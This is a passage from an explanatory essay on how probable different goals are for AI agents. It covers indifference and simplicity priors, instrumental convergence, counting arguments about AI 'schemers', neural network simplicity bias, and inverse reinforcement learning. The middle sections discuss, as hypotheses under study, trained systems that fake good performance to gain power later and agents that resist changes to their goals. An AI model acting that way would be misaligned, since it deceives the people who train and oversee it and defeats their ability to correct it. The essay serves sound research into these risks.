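It doesn't follow that only a few goals are plausible. The order of the list determines which ten goals get nearly all the probability, and the mathematics doesn't determine that order. Talia's goal of counting the grass has a probability of 1/8 if it is third on the list and about one in a trillion if it is fortieth. The finite set of goals that gets nearly all the probability can also be enormous. Another prior could divide 99% of the probability equally among the first 10¹⁰⁰ goals and spread the remaining 1% over all the others. So the infinite number of goals doesn't make any particular goal more probable than another. A ranking needs some other justification, such as the simplicity of a goal or the history of the agent.

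### Dividing up a finite list

One could avoid these problems by considering only finitely many goals. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recommends restricting mathematical definitions of AI to finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. If we apply this to goals and describe each one in 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions, and each can have the same probability. But several descriptions might refer to the same goal, so equal probabilities for descriptions don't guarantee equal probabilities for goals.

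The *principle of indifference* is the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its main difficulty is that these probabilities depend on what we count as one possibility. Suppose an agent can get tea, coffee or water, and we want to know the probability that it values tea most. The principle gives 1/3. If we count black and white coffee separately, there are four outcomes and the principle gives 1/4, even though we have learned nothing new about how much the agent likes tea.

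We could also count only two possibilities, that the agent values A most or that it doesn't, and give each a probability of 1/2. Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this trick can make any event 50% probable. They add that coins and dice are poor evidence for the principle, because people make them so that each side comes up equally often.

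*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a geometrical example known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. Then draw a straight line at random from one point on the circle to another. The probability that this line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses it:

- If one picks both ends of the line at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
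- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If one picks the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

All three methods are random, so calling the line "random" doesn't determine the answer. We need to know how someone drew the line or, for a goal, how the agent came to have it.

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we can keep the principle if we apply it only to the most basic facts in an explanation. Suppose a machine makes cubes by first choosing the length of a side. The length explains the volume, so we should treat all lengths as equally probable, not all volumes. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post suggests another defence, which is to admit that equal probabilities are an assumption. Someone may judge two goals equally probable, as long as she doesn't claim that this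 follows from knowing nothing about them. This is more honest, but it leaves other people free to make a different assumption.

### Utility functions on a circle

So far, each goal has been a separate item on a list, but goals can also vary in degree. One agent might like tea slightly more than coffee, while another might like it far more. With three outcomes, one can draw all these possibilities as a circle.

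A utility function for outcomes A, B and C consists of three numbers (a, b, c). Subtracting their average from each number fixes the arbitrary zero point and makes them add up to 0. Dividing all three results by the square root of the sum of their squares then fixes the scale. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (30, 20, 20) both become roughly (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). The resulting points form a circle in three-dimensional space. Every coherent set of preferences over gambles between A, B and C corresponds to exactly one point on this circle, except complete indifference, which has to be left out.

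The natural way to treat these preferences equally is to make the probability of any arc of the circle proportional to its length. Each single point then has probability 0. This doesn't violate countable additivity, because a circle has too many points to list, even in an infinite list.

There are six ways to rank three outcomes without ties, and each takes up an arc of 60 degrees. So each ranking has a probability of 1/6, the probability that A is best is 1/3, and the probability that A is better than B is 1/2. Any other measure that treats the three outcomes alike and gives ties a probability of 0 yields the same probabilities.

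Such measures can still give different probabilities for the *strength* of the agent's preferences. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The probability that the middle outcome's utility is between 0.25 and 0.75 is about 54% if we treat all arcs of the same length as equally likely, and 50% if we treat all utilities for the middle outcome as equally likely. The difference is small here, but it could be much larger under other measures, such as one where the middle outcome is usually almost as good as the best.

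The circle also depends on there being exactly three outcomes. If we divide B in two, the circle becomes a sphere and the probability that A is best falls to 1/4, as before. Some ordinary goals also get zero probability. For example, if Talia wants only to finish her count and doesn't care which of the other two outcomes she gets otherwise, her preferences are a single point on the circle.

### Averaging over random desires

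Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to want some of the same things as means. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. He thinks nearly any agent has reason to survive, keep its present goals and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve almost anything. Gallow tests the idea by asking what his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, would probably do if her desires were random.

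He can't answer this just by counting desires. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. He therefore needs probabilities for Sia's possible desires. He supposes that there are finitely many worlds and makes three main assumptions about D(W), the number that her desires give to world W:

- The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world.
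- D(W) is as likely to be a given amount above this value as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

For some results, he also assumes that every world's value follows the same bell curve. With three worlds, this gives the same probabilities as treating equal arcs of the circle as equally likely.

Gallow finds that Sia is just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If her only options were to gather resources or not, the chance that she would gather them would be 50%. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, and an average tends to be less extreme than a single number, so a gamble is less often the best option. It is also less often the worst. On the bell-curve assumption,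 the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to:

√(Σ P(W)²)

P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. An act that is certain to lead to one world has a spread of 1, while an even gamble between two worlds has a spread of about 0.71. If Sia must choose between one act with a certain outcome and two even gambles, and no two of these options can lead to the same world, she chooses the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%.

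Sia also tends to keep her options open. Suppose someone offers her five prizes, one a day, and she can take only one and cares only about which one she gets. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so on the bell-curve assumption there is an 80% chance that she will wait. For a similar reason, she tends to preserve her desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep her present desires and choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires lets her reach two of the three possible worlds. If each world is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that she keeps her desires.

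These tendencies are weaker than they may sound. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Since playing leads to more possible choices, random desires make her more likely to play. So a tendency to keep options open isn't the same as a tendency to survive. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they still rarely choose it. Gallow concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's suggestion that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

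The third assumption, independence, is the hardest to accept. If Talia would like a world in which she finishes her count and it rains in Peru, she would presumably also like one in which she finishes it and Peru stays dry. Independence rules out this inference. It also makes the results depend on how finely we divide the worlds. If we split the outcome of the certain act into two equally probable worlds, one with rain in Peru and one without, its spread falls from 1 to 0.71, and Sia is no longer any more likely to choose it than the gambles. Gallow could require us to describe every world in full detail, but then independence becomes even less believable, because Sia's attitudes to two worlds would be unrelated even when the worlds differed only in a tiny detail.

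In a reply to a critic, Gallow says that the way he spreads probabilities is the natural place to object, but he asks what distribution his critics would use instead. The challenge is fair because anyone who claims that *most* goals would lead an agent to seek power also needs some way to measure goals. His calculation shows that that claim doesn't follow from treating all desires alike in the most obvious way.

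### Counting the goals of trained AI systems

People also use counting to predict the goals of trained AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses an argument about *schemers*, AI systems that do well in training because this will help them gain power later. Training usually changes a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps that each tend to improve its performance.

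In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as gold coins, something closely associated with them, or the reward itself. But a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future, and collect the coins so that it can pursue that goal later. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because far more schemers' goals than non-schemers' goals lead to high reward.

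What Carlsmith calls the *strict* version treats every individual system that gets high reward as equally probable. He doesn't accept this version, because training may favour one type of system over another. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know what he prefers, we may be inclined to give each cuisine, rather than each restaurant, a similar probability. The same choice arises for AI systems, which Carlsmith divides into schemers and three other types. If each type is equally probable, the probability of a schemer is 1/4, but if each individual system is equally probable, it is nearly 1.

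He also thinks large numbers can be misleading. Almost every arrangement of car parts isn't a car, but people still build cars. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ goals that would make a system a schemer for every goal that wouldn't. If each training step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome these odds, and a large training run may have over a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the steps would help only if training favoured non-schemers.

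Carlsmith himself is persuaded by a *hazy* version of the argument. He argues that because there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get high reward, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training would prevent it. The number of goals still matters in this version. For example, he wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that a system does well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

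### Would the same argument show that neural networks can't learn?

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network that learned to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network was trained on only 992 pairs, and nearly all the assignments that get those right get nearly all the rest wrong. If these assignments were all equally probable, the network would have only a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new sum right. But networks trained on this problem do learn to add pairs that weren't in their training data.

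Belrose and Pope cite experiments showing that bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of networks that worked properly, but ordinary training still found the good ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data. They think the hazy version fails too, because people could have used it to predict that networks would memorise examples without learning the rule, since there are "lots of ways" to do that. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 2023 estimate was roughly 25%, for goal-directed systems advanced enough to scheme.

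Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and other commenters reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training changes a network's parameters, so one should count settings of the parameters. Many settings can produce the same answers. For example, if a network has 100 bits of memory and memorising the examples takes 60, the other 40 can have any values, which gives 2⁴⁰ settings. If a general rule for addition takes only 20 bits, 80 are free and there are 2⁸⁰ settings. The rule has about a trillion times as many settings as the memorised answers, so counting settings would lead us to expect the network to learn addition.

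Belrose and Pope answer that the argument for schemers misuses the mathematics just as badly, and they deny that simplified models of this kind describe real neural networks. They are right that one can't count parameter settings for addition and then go back to counting goals for scheming. But their example doesn't show that few parameter settings produce schemers. The example is a strong objection to the strict version of the argument, which Carlsmith had already rejected, and a weaker one to the hazy version.

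The two cases also differ in what tests can detect. Developers will soon notice if a network has only memorised its examples, because it will get new sums wrong. A capable schemer would answer them correctly, since good performance serves its hidden goal. One commenter on the post argues that almost any goal is therefore compatible with success in training, but accepts that counting is very weak evidence if we have other grounds for thinking that AI systems won't be able to scheme.

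Belrose and Pope also deny that goals are the right things to count. They think an AI system learns many habits of response, which people describe as a goal when it is convenient. Some people instead imagine that the system has a slot for its goal and separate machinery for achieving whatever is in the slot. If that were true, Huemer's rule might allow us to treat all the possible contents of the slot as equally probable, because the goal would explain the behaviour. A commenter answers Belrose and Pope that it is much easier to predict what a chess program will do by saying that it is trying to win than by listing its habits. This is a good reason to talk about goals, but it doesn't show that training chooses a goal first and adds the habits afterwards.

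Some people accept that there is no uniquely correct way to measure goals but think the choice makes little difference. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* says that goals friendly to humans would be a tiny share of all goals on almost any measure, unless the measure was designed to favor them. The post's author replies that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments", because it treats all the possible measures as roughly equal. The author agrees that counting provides some evidence, but says it provides less the further it is from how people train AI systems.

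The author uses legs as an example. Suppose we could list every possible set of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these creatures would have legs, and most would be little more than blobs of brain tissue. Yet known animals that intelligent very often have legs, because evolution didn't pick their DNA at random. The author thinks nobody yet knows how hard it would be to find a training process that made AI systems harmless to humans as reliably as evolution gave animals legs.

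## Are simpler goals more probable?

Any prior over an endless list of goals has to favour some of them, and many people think it should favour the simple ones. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the principle into a precise method of prediction by measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. One can measure the simplicity of goals the same way.

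Consider only goals that a computer program could express. The program for a goal takes a description of an outcome and prints the utility that the goal gives it. Talia's program would print 1 for every outcome in which she finishes counting her grass and 0 for every other. Many programs would do this, some of them needlessly long. The number of bits in the shortest one is the goal's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, K. The *simplicity prior* makes the probability of each goal proportional to:

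2⁻ᴷ

A goal whose program is K bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a goal that is 10 bits shorter is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable, and one that is 30 bits shorter is about a billion times as probable. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

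As Carlsmith notes, any prior over an infinite list must favour short programs to some extent. Only finitely many goals can be at least as probable as Talia's, so every goal whose program exceeds a certain length is less probable than hers. The simplicity prior favours short programs much more strongly, halving the weight with each additional bit.

### The choice of language

The description length of a goal depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for counting grass would make Talia's goal very short. The *invariance theorem* limits this effect. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every goal g:

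|K_A(g) − K_B(g)| ≤ c

To see why, suppose we have an interpreter written in A that can run any program written in B. Putting it in front of B's shortest program for g gives a program for g in A. So K_A(g) can exceed K_B(g) by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same kind of bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

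The constant is the same for every goal, but it can still reverse the order of two goals. Suppose g is d bits shorter than h in language A. Switching to B might make g longer by up to c bits and h shorter by up to c bits, so the theorem guarantees only that:

K_B(h) − K_B(g) ≥ d − 2c

Goal g is therefore certain to remain shorter only if d is greater than 2c. If c is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text and very short for an interpreter, the gap must be more than 2,000 bits. An advantage of 10 bits in A could become a disadvantage of 1,990 bits in B, so a goal that was 1,024 times as probable as its rival in A could be about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less probable in B.

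*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains that people can safely ignore the constant, as they often do, only if they choose the languages first. If we fix two languages, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero as the strings of data get longer. But if we fix the string first, the difference in its complexity between two languages chosen afterwards can be as large as we like. Someone who asks whether an agent is more likely to count grass or sand has already fixed the two goals, so her choice of language could determine the answer.

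Even within one language, no program can work out K for every goal. To prove that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for its goal, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop. If we find a program for a goal, K is at most that program's length, but we usually can't tell how much smaller it is. Researchers therefore estimate complexity with compression methods like those used for zip files.

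### One goal or a whole set

Even if each simple goal is more probable than each complicated one, an agent may still be more likely to have a complicated goal, because there are more of them. Suppose one goal takes 20 bits to describe, 32,768 others take 30 bits each, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability. The simple goal is then 1,024 times as probable as any one of the others, but together the others are 32 times as probable as the simple goal.

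People who worry about harmful AI usually want to know the probability of a whole set of goals, and here the choice of language matters even more. Imagine an idealised training process that rules out every goal that fails some test and picks one of the remaining goals according to the simplicity prior. Suppose at least one harmful goal, b, passes the test. We can then take any general-purpose language and change it in two ways:

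- The one-bit program "1" now stands for b.
- Every old program still works, but only with ten 0s in front of it.

The new language can express everything the old one could. The weight of b is now 1/2. All the other goals together weigh at most 1/1,024, because their programs are ten bits longer than before. So the probability that training picks b is at least:

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/1,024) = 512/513 ≈ 99.8%

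Adding more 0s brings this probability as close to 100% as we like. If "1" instead stands for a harmless goal that passes the test, the probability of a harmful goal falls as close to 0 as we like. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because each extra 0 can increase the constant c. Harmful goals have a definite probability in any particular language, but we can't limit it just by assuming that the prior favours simplicity.

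The simplicity prior also weakens arguments that rely on the number of harmful goals. Suppose a short procedure turns each harmless goal into 1,024 harmful variants. Specifying one variant adds 10 bits to the original goal's description. Ignoring the bits needed to describe the procedure, each variant has about 1/1,024 of the original's weight, so all of them together weigh about as much as the original. If describing the procedure takes another 100 bits, the variants together are guaranteed only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight. They may have more if some of them have shorter descriptions of their own, but their number alone doesn't make a harmful goal more probable than a harmless one.

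The language with the extra 0s is obviously rigged, but it is hard to say what an unbiased language would be. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that we can interpret *any* prior as a preference for simplicity. If a prior gives something a probability of 1/1,024, we can design a code that describes it in 10 bits. They propose to replace simplicity with *accessibility*, which depends on the information someone already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough to describe it to someone who has memorised the play.

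Applied to goals, this idea implies that no goal is simple or complicated in itself. "Keep the lawn tidy" is a short instruction for a machine that has learned about gardens from human writing, but a very long one for a machine that must define a lawn in terms of atoms. So we would need to know a lot about an agent to say which goals are simple for it. Sterkenburg makes a related point about prediction. He thinks arguments for a "most natural" language look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about what to expect.

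### What the goal is about

A goal about the agent's own history, meaning the complete record of what it observes and does, may be much simpler than the goals people usually think of as simple, such as making paperclips. For example, a goal could assign a value of 1 if the agent takes action 3 at step 1,000,000, and 0 otherwise. Specifying the step takes about 20 bits and picking one of eight actions takes 3, plus a little more for the rest of the rule. A program for making paperclips may have to define a paperclip, which is likely to take far more.

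An even shorter rule assigns 0 to every history, which makes all behaviour equally good. Any behaviour that a short program can produce is also ideal under a short rule, which assigns 1 if the agent does what the program would do and 0 if it doesn't. By this standard, a machine that twitches once a minute is pursuing a simple goal perfectly. A simplicity prior over goals about whole histories therefore needn't favour goals that look sensible to us. We could exclude these rules by considering only goals about the state of the world, but that adds an assumption about what agents want.

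*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tries to avoid explaining an agent's behaviour with convoluted reward functions. It treats a reward function as simple if it is *sparse*, meaning that it rewards only a few of the possible moves from one state to another (1% of them in one version). But a sparse reward function doesn't always have a short description. Rewarding every even-numbered move is easy to describe but not sparse, while rewarding one arbitrary move is as sparse as possible, however long the move takes to describe. So this measure wouldn't exclude a goal like taking action 3 at step 1,000,000 either.

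### Why should simplicity matter?

Occam's razor is plausible for theories because the world seems to contain many simple patterns, so a learner who expects them will often be right. Carlsmith notes that this reason doesn't carry over easily to goals. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a mind to discover, so a simple goal is no more likely to be correct than a complex one. Training might still favour simple goals if a bias toward simple theories carries over to goals. Carlsmith compares this to a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories tend to be true in other areas.

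He also warns against what he calls *trivial simplicity*. Suppose a thousand people in a town are equally likely to have committed a murder. Showing that the murderer is a man takes less evidence than showing that he is a man with brown hair and a dog. We could call the first claim simpler, but if we only mean that it is more probable to begin with, simplicity can't explain why it is more probable. *Scheming AIs* applies the same point to schemers. They may be probable as a group because there are many possible ones, but this doesn't show that any one of them has a simple goal.

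Carlsmith finds another reason more convincing. A neural network has a limited number of parameters. If it can do a task with fewer of them, it can use the rest for something else and so get more reward. Training would therefore tend to favour algorithms that use few parameters, which needn't be the ones with the shortest programs in a given language. This argument applies only to minds with a similar limit, so it doesn't support a simplicity prior over all possible minds.

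### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

The best evidence that networks favour simplicity comes from experiments on functions, which are rules that assign an output to every input. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity by compressing its list of 128 answers.

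In an ordinary network, the probability of a single function fell roughly in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the total probability of all the functions at each level of complexity is roughly proportional to:

2ᴷ × 2⁻ᴷ = 1

So before training, the network was about as likely to compute a function at one level of complexity as at another, even though each simple function was far more probable than each complicated one.

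To find out whether this bias helps networks learn, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that advantage was too small to offset the huge number of complicated ones. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. When it was very complicated, both kinds did badly. Choosing at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing. This helps explain why a network can learn to add numbers even though nearly all functions that fit its training examples are useless.

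Later work suggests that the strength of the bias depends on a network's design. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that common designs strongly favour simple functions. But *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks designed to favour complicated functions. It also describes recent work on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. That work found their bias so extreme that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data.

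Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between neural networks and program length. Developers often use *weight decay*, which keeps pushing a network's parameters towards zero during training. Musat considers networks that can repeat the same calculation in a loop and that store each parameter with limited precision. For a function f with a large K, the smallest total size of the parameters that can compute it, in suitable units, is approximately:

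K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Keeping the parameters small is therefore similar to keeping the program short. But the theorem is about the smallest network that could compute the function, and training may not find that network. Musat's partial results also suggest that choosing parameters at random wouldn't reproduce the simplicity prior in networks of this kind. As the networks get larger, either almost none of the randomly chosen ones have small parameters, or almost all of them never produce any output.

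It is therefore unclear how closely real networks follow Solomonoff's theory. In an earlier version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and his co-authors say more work is needed to find out whether the connection is "superficial or profound". Sterkenburg finds the match with a popular compression method interesting, but doubts that it reveals a single, universal kind of simplicity. He would rather ask which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

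### From simple functions to simple goals

These experiments measured the functions that networks computed, which are different from goals. A network's function covers everything it does, while a goal is at most part of the explanation for that behaviour. A simple goal can produce behaviour that looks complicated. For example, the conditions for winning at chess are easy to state, but a list of the best moves in every position would probably be very hard for an ordinary compression method to shorten. Simple behaviour can also serve a complicated goal. A machine that answers "no" to every question computes one of the simplest possible functions, but it might do so as part of an elaborate plan. A simple function doesn't even determine whether an agent wants something or its opposite. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that opposite reward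 functions can explain the same behaviour about equally simply.

A bias towards simple algorithms would favour simple goals if the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. Evan Hubinger uses a model like this, which adds up the complexity of a system's picture of the world, its planning method and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between systems. Schemers then have an advantage, because many goals could motivate scheming and training can select the simplest. Carlsmith replies that the rest of the algorithm may differ too. A schemer has to work out when to cooperate and when to stop, which might take extra parameters.

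He also thinks a system may need very little extra information to turn a concept it already has into a goal. The Japanese concept of *wabi-sabi*, an appreciation of beauty that is imperfect and impermanent, seems more complicated than the concept of pleasure. But once a system has both concepts, it might need only a pointer to one of them to make it a goal. Suppose the system has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a quadrillion. A 50-bit label can pick out any of them, so an efficient system needs at most 50 bits for an average pointer. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing the goal with the simplest pointer instead of an average one saves at most 50 parameters, out of perhaps a trillion.

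Although this is a tiny share of the network, it could still make a large difference in probability. Under the simplicity prior, a goal that takes 50 more bits is about a quadrillion times less probable. So Carlsmith's estimate shows a small advantage only if training favours simplicity less strongly than the prior does. He doesn't assume that training matches the prior, and Mingard's experiments don't settle whether it does, because they measured the bias for functions rather than for goals.

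Carlsmith considers what a very strong bias towards simple goals would predict. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal for a system that understood the world well, training might produce a system with that goal, even if its developers had only ever rewarded it for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this and finds it more natural to expect a goal related to gold. One could reply that concepts that matter during training become simpler for the system. But then gold would be simple because of the training, and the same effect would make the developers' intended goal simpler too.

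## Can an agent's behaviour reveal its goal?

Watching an agent can reveal a lot about its goal, but only with some assumption about how it turns goals into actions. Suppose an agent can take an apple or a pear. Before it chooses, we think there is a 0.8 probability that it wants apples and a 0.2 probability that it wants pears. We also think it takes the fruit it wants 88% of the time. If it takes a pear, Bayes' rule gives:

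P(wants pears | one pear) = (0.88 × 0.2) / (0.88 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.8) ≈ 0.65

If it then takes a second pear:

P(wants pears | two pears) = (0.88² × 0.2) / (0.88² × 0.2 + 0.12² × 0.8) ≈ 0.93

Each pear multiplies the odds that it wants pears by 0.88/0.12, or about 7, so a few choices can outweigh a strong prior.

Suppose some agents are contrary and take the fruit they *don't* want 88% of the time. A contrary agent that wants apples takes pears exactly as often as an ordinary agent that wants pears, so we can't tell the two apart from their choices. If one in ten of the agents that want each fruit is contrary, the probability that ours wants pears never rises above about 0.69, however many pears it takes. If half are contrary, the probability stays at 0.2, however many choices we see.

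### Working backwards to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer learns behaviour that earns a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines suitable reward functions. A reward function is often much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation. It can also apply to new situations, so a self-driving car that has inferred what expert drivers care about can use this on roads where nobody has shown it how to drive.

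Ng and Russell noticed that the problem always has a useless solution, a reward function that assigns 0 to everything and so makes any behaviour optimal. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour earns more than the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero function, which rewards all behaviour equally. But among the functions that fit the behaviour, the one with the largest margin needn't be the agent's real goal.

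The Bayesian version gives each reward function a prior and updates it as the agent acts. It needs a likelihood, and a common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which says that better actions are more probable but not certain:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after action a, and the sum runs over all the actions b it could take. β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. The agent chooses at random if β is 0, and almost always takes the best action if β is very large. When the fruit an agent wants is worth 1 and the other fruit is worth 0, a β of 2 gives the 88% in the example.

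In this version, behaviour can also be evidence against the zero function. An agent that cared about neither fruit would take ten pears in a row with a probability of 1/1,024, while an ordinary agent that wanted pears would do so with a probability of about 0.28. Ten pears in a row therefore favour wanting pears over wanting nothing by about 285 to 1. But the contrary agent is just an agent with a β of −2. If we reverse the sign of β and of every reward, all the probabilities stay the same, so we can't tell from the data which signs are right.

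Real people make mistakes that aren't random, even if a negative β seems far-fetched. Howard, for example, is so afraid of needles that he refuses the injections he needs to live past fifty. If he refuses every time, a program that models all mistakes as random will infer that he would rather die young.

One can try to build such biases into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe work on people who are impatient in inconsistent ways or who dislike risk. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. But they think no model will ever be completely accurate, since that would require answering many of the main questions of psychology.

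### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if an agent plans perfectly, many reward functions can fit what it does. Some differences between them, such as a change of scale, are harmless.

Other differences between reward functions affect behaviour only if the agent's surroundings change. Suppose a household robot has to start and end each day in the hall. One reward function gives it 10 points for delivering the post and nothing for anything else. Another also gives it 3 points whenever it enters the kitchen and takes away 3 whenever it leaves. The robot leaves the kitchen as often as it enters, so the extra points cancel out and the same behaviour is best under both functions. But if the robot could end its day in the kitchen, the second function would give it a reason to do so.

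The general form of this change is:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next one, E is the expected value, and γ, which is 1 in the example, is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. For the robot it is −3 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem for agents whose choices have Boltzmann noise. However much we watch such an agent in one environment, its behaviour determines its reward function only up to changes of this form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a more general setting, where the behaviour also leaves open how the agent would value situations it never reaches.

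Moving the agent to other environments can help identify its goal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, but show that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity. For example, one could let the robot end the day anywhere. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh have shown that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The experimenter must be able to design the environments and observe everything, and the agent must act optimally in all of them.

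*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that would lead the players of a game to behave approximately as they would under the true reward, rather than for the true reward itself. This makes sense for predicting or imitating the players. But as Skalse and Abate point out, someone who wants to know an agent's actual goal needs the inferred goal to be correct.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's results

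Amin and Singh's experiments work only if the agent acts optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They also suppose that an observer already knows the agent's whole *policy* π, which specifies what it does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if:

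p(R) = π

Their first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. More experiments can't reveal which reward function is right, because the observer already knows what the agent would do in all of them.

Howard's behaviour, for example, has at least these five explanations:

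| What Howard wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| A long life, and to avoid injections | Sensibly, but he overreacts to vivid threats |
| Nothing | He does what Howard does, whatever he wants |
| To do each thing he does, at the moment he does it | He takes the most rewarding action available |
| To avoid each thing he does, at the moment he does it | He takes the least rewarding action available |
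| An early death, and injections | As in the first row, but he aims for the reverse of what he wants |

All five predict the same behaviour, including what Howard would say if asked about his goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three *degenerate*, because either the goal or the planner contains all the information about how Howard behaves. The last row is the first with a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner.

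A machine that tried to help Howard could therefore go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the machine follows, some goal that fits Howard's behaviour would give it at least half the maximum regret possible across all policies and goals.

### Why simplicity doesn't solve the problem

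Most people would choose the first row of the table, perhaps because the others seem contrived. One might hope that a prior based on description length would make the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that it needn't. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a goal that fit the agent can work out its policy by running the planner on the goal. So the policy's description is at most slightly longer than that of any pair that fits.
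2. Anyone who has the policy can describe each degenerate pair with a few more bits. For example, "it wants nothing and always follows this policy" adds very little to the policy itself.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

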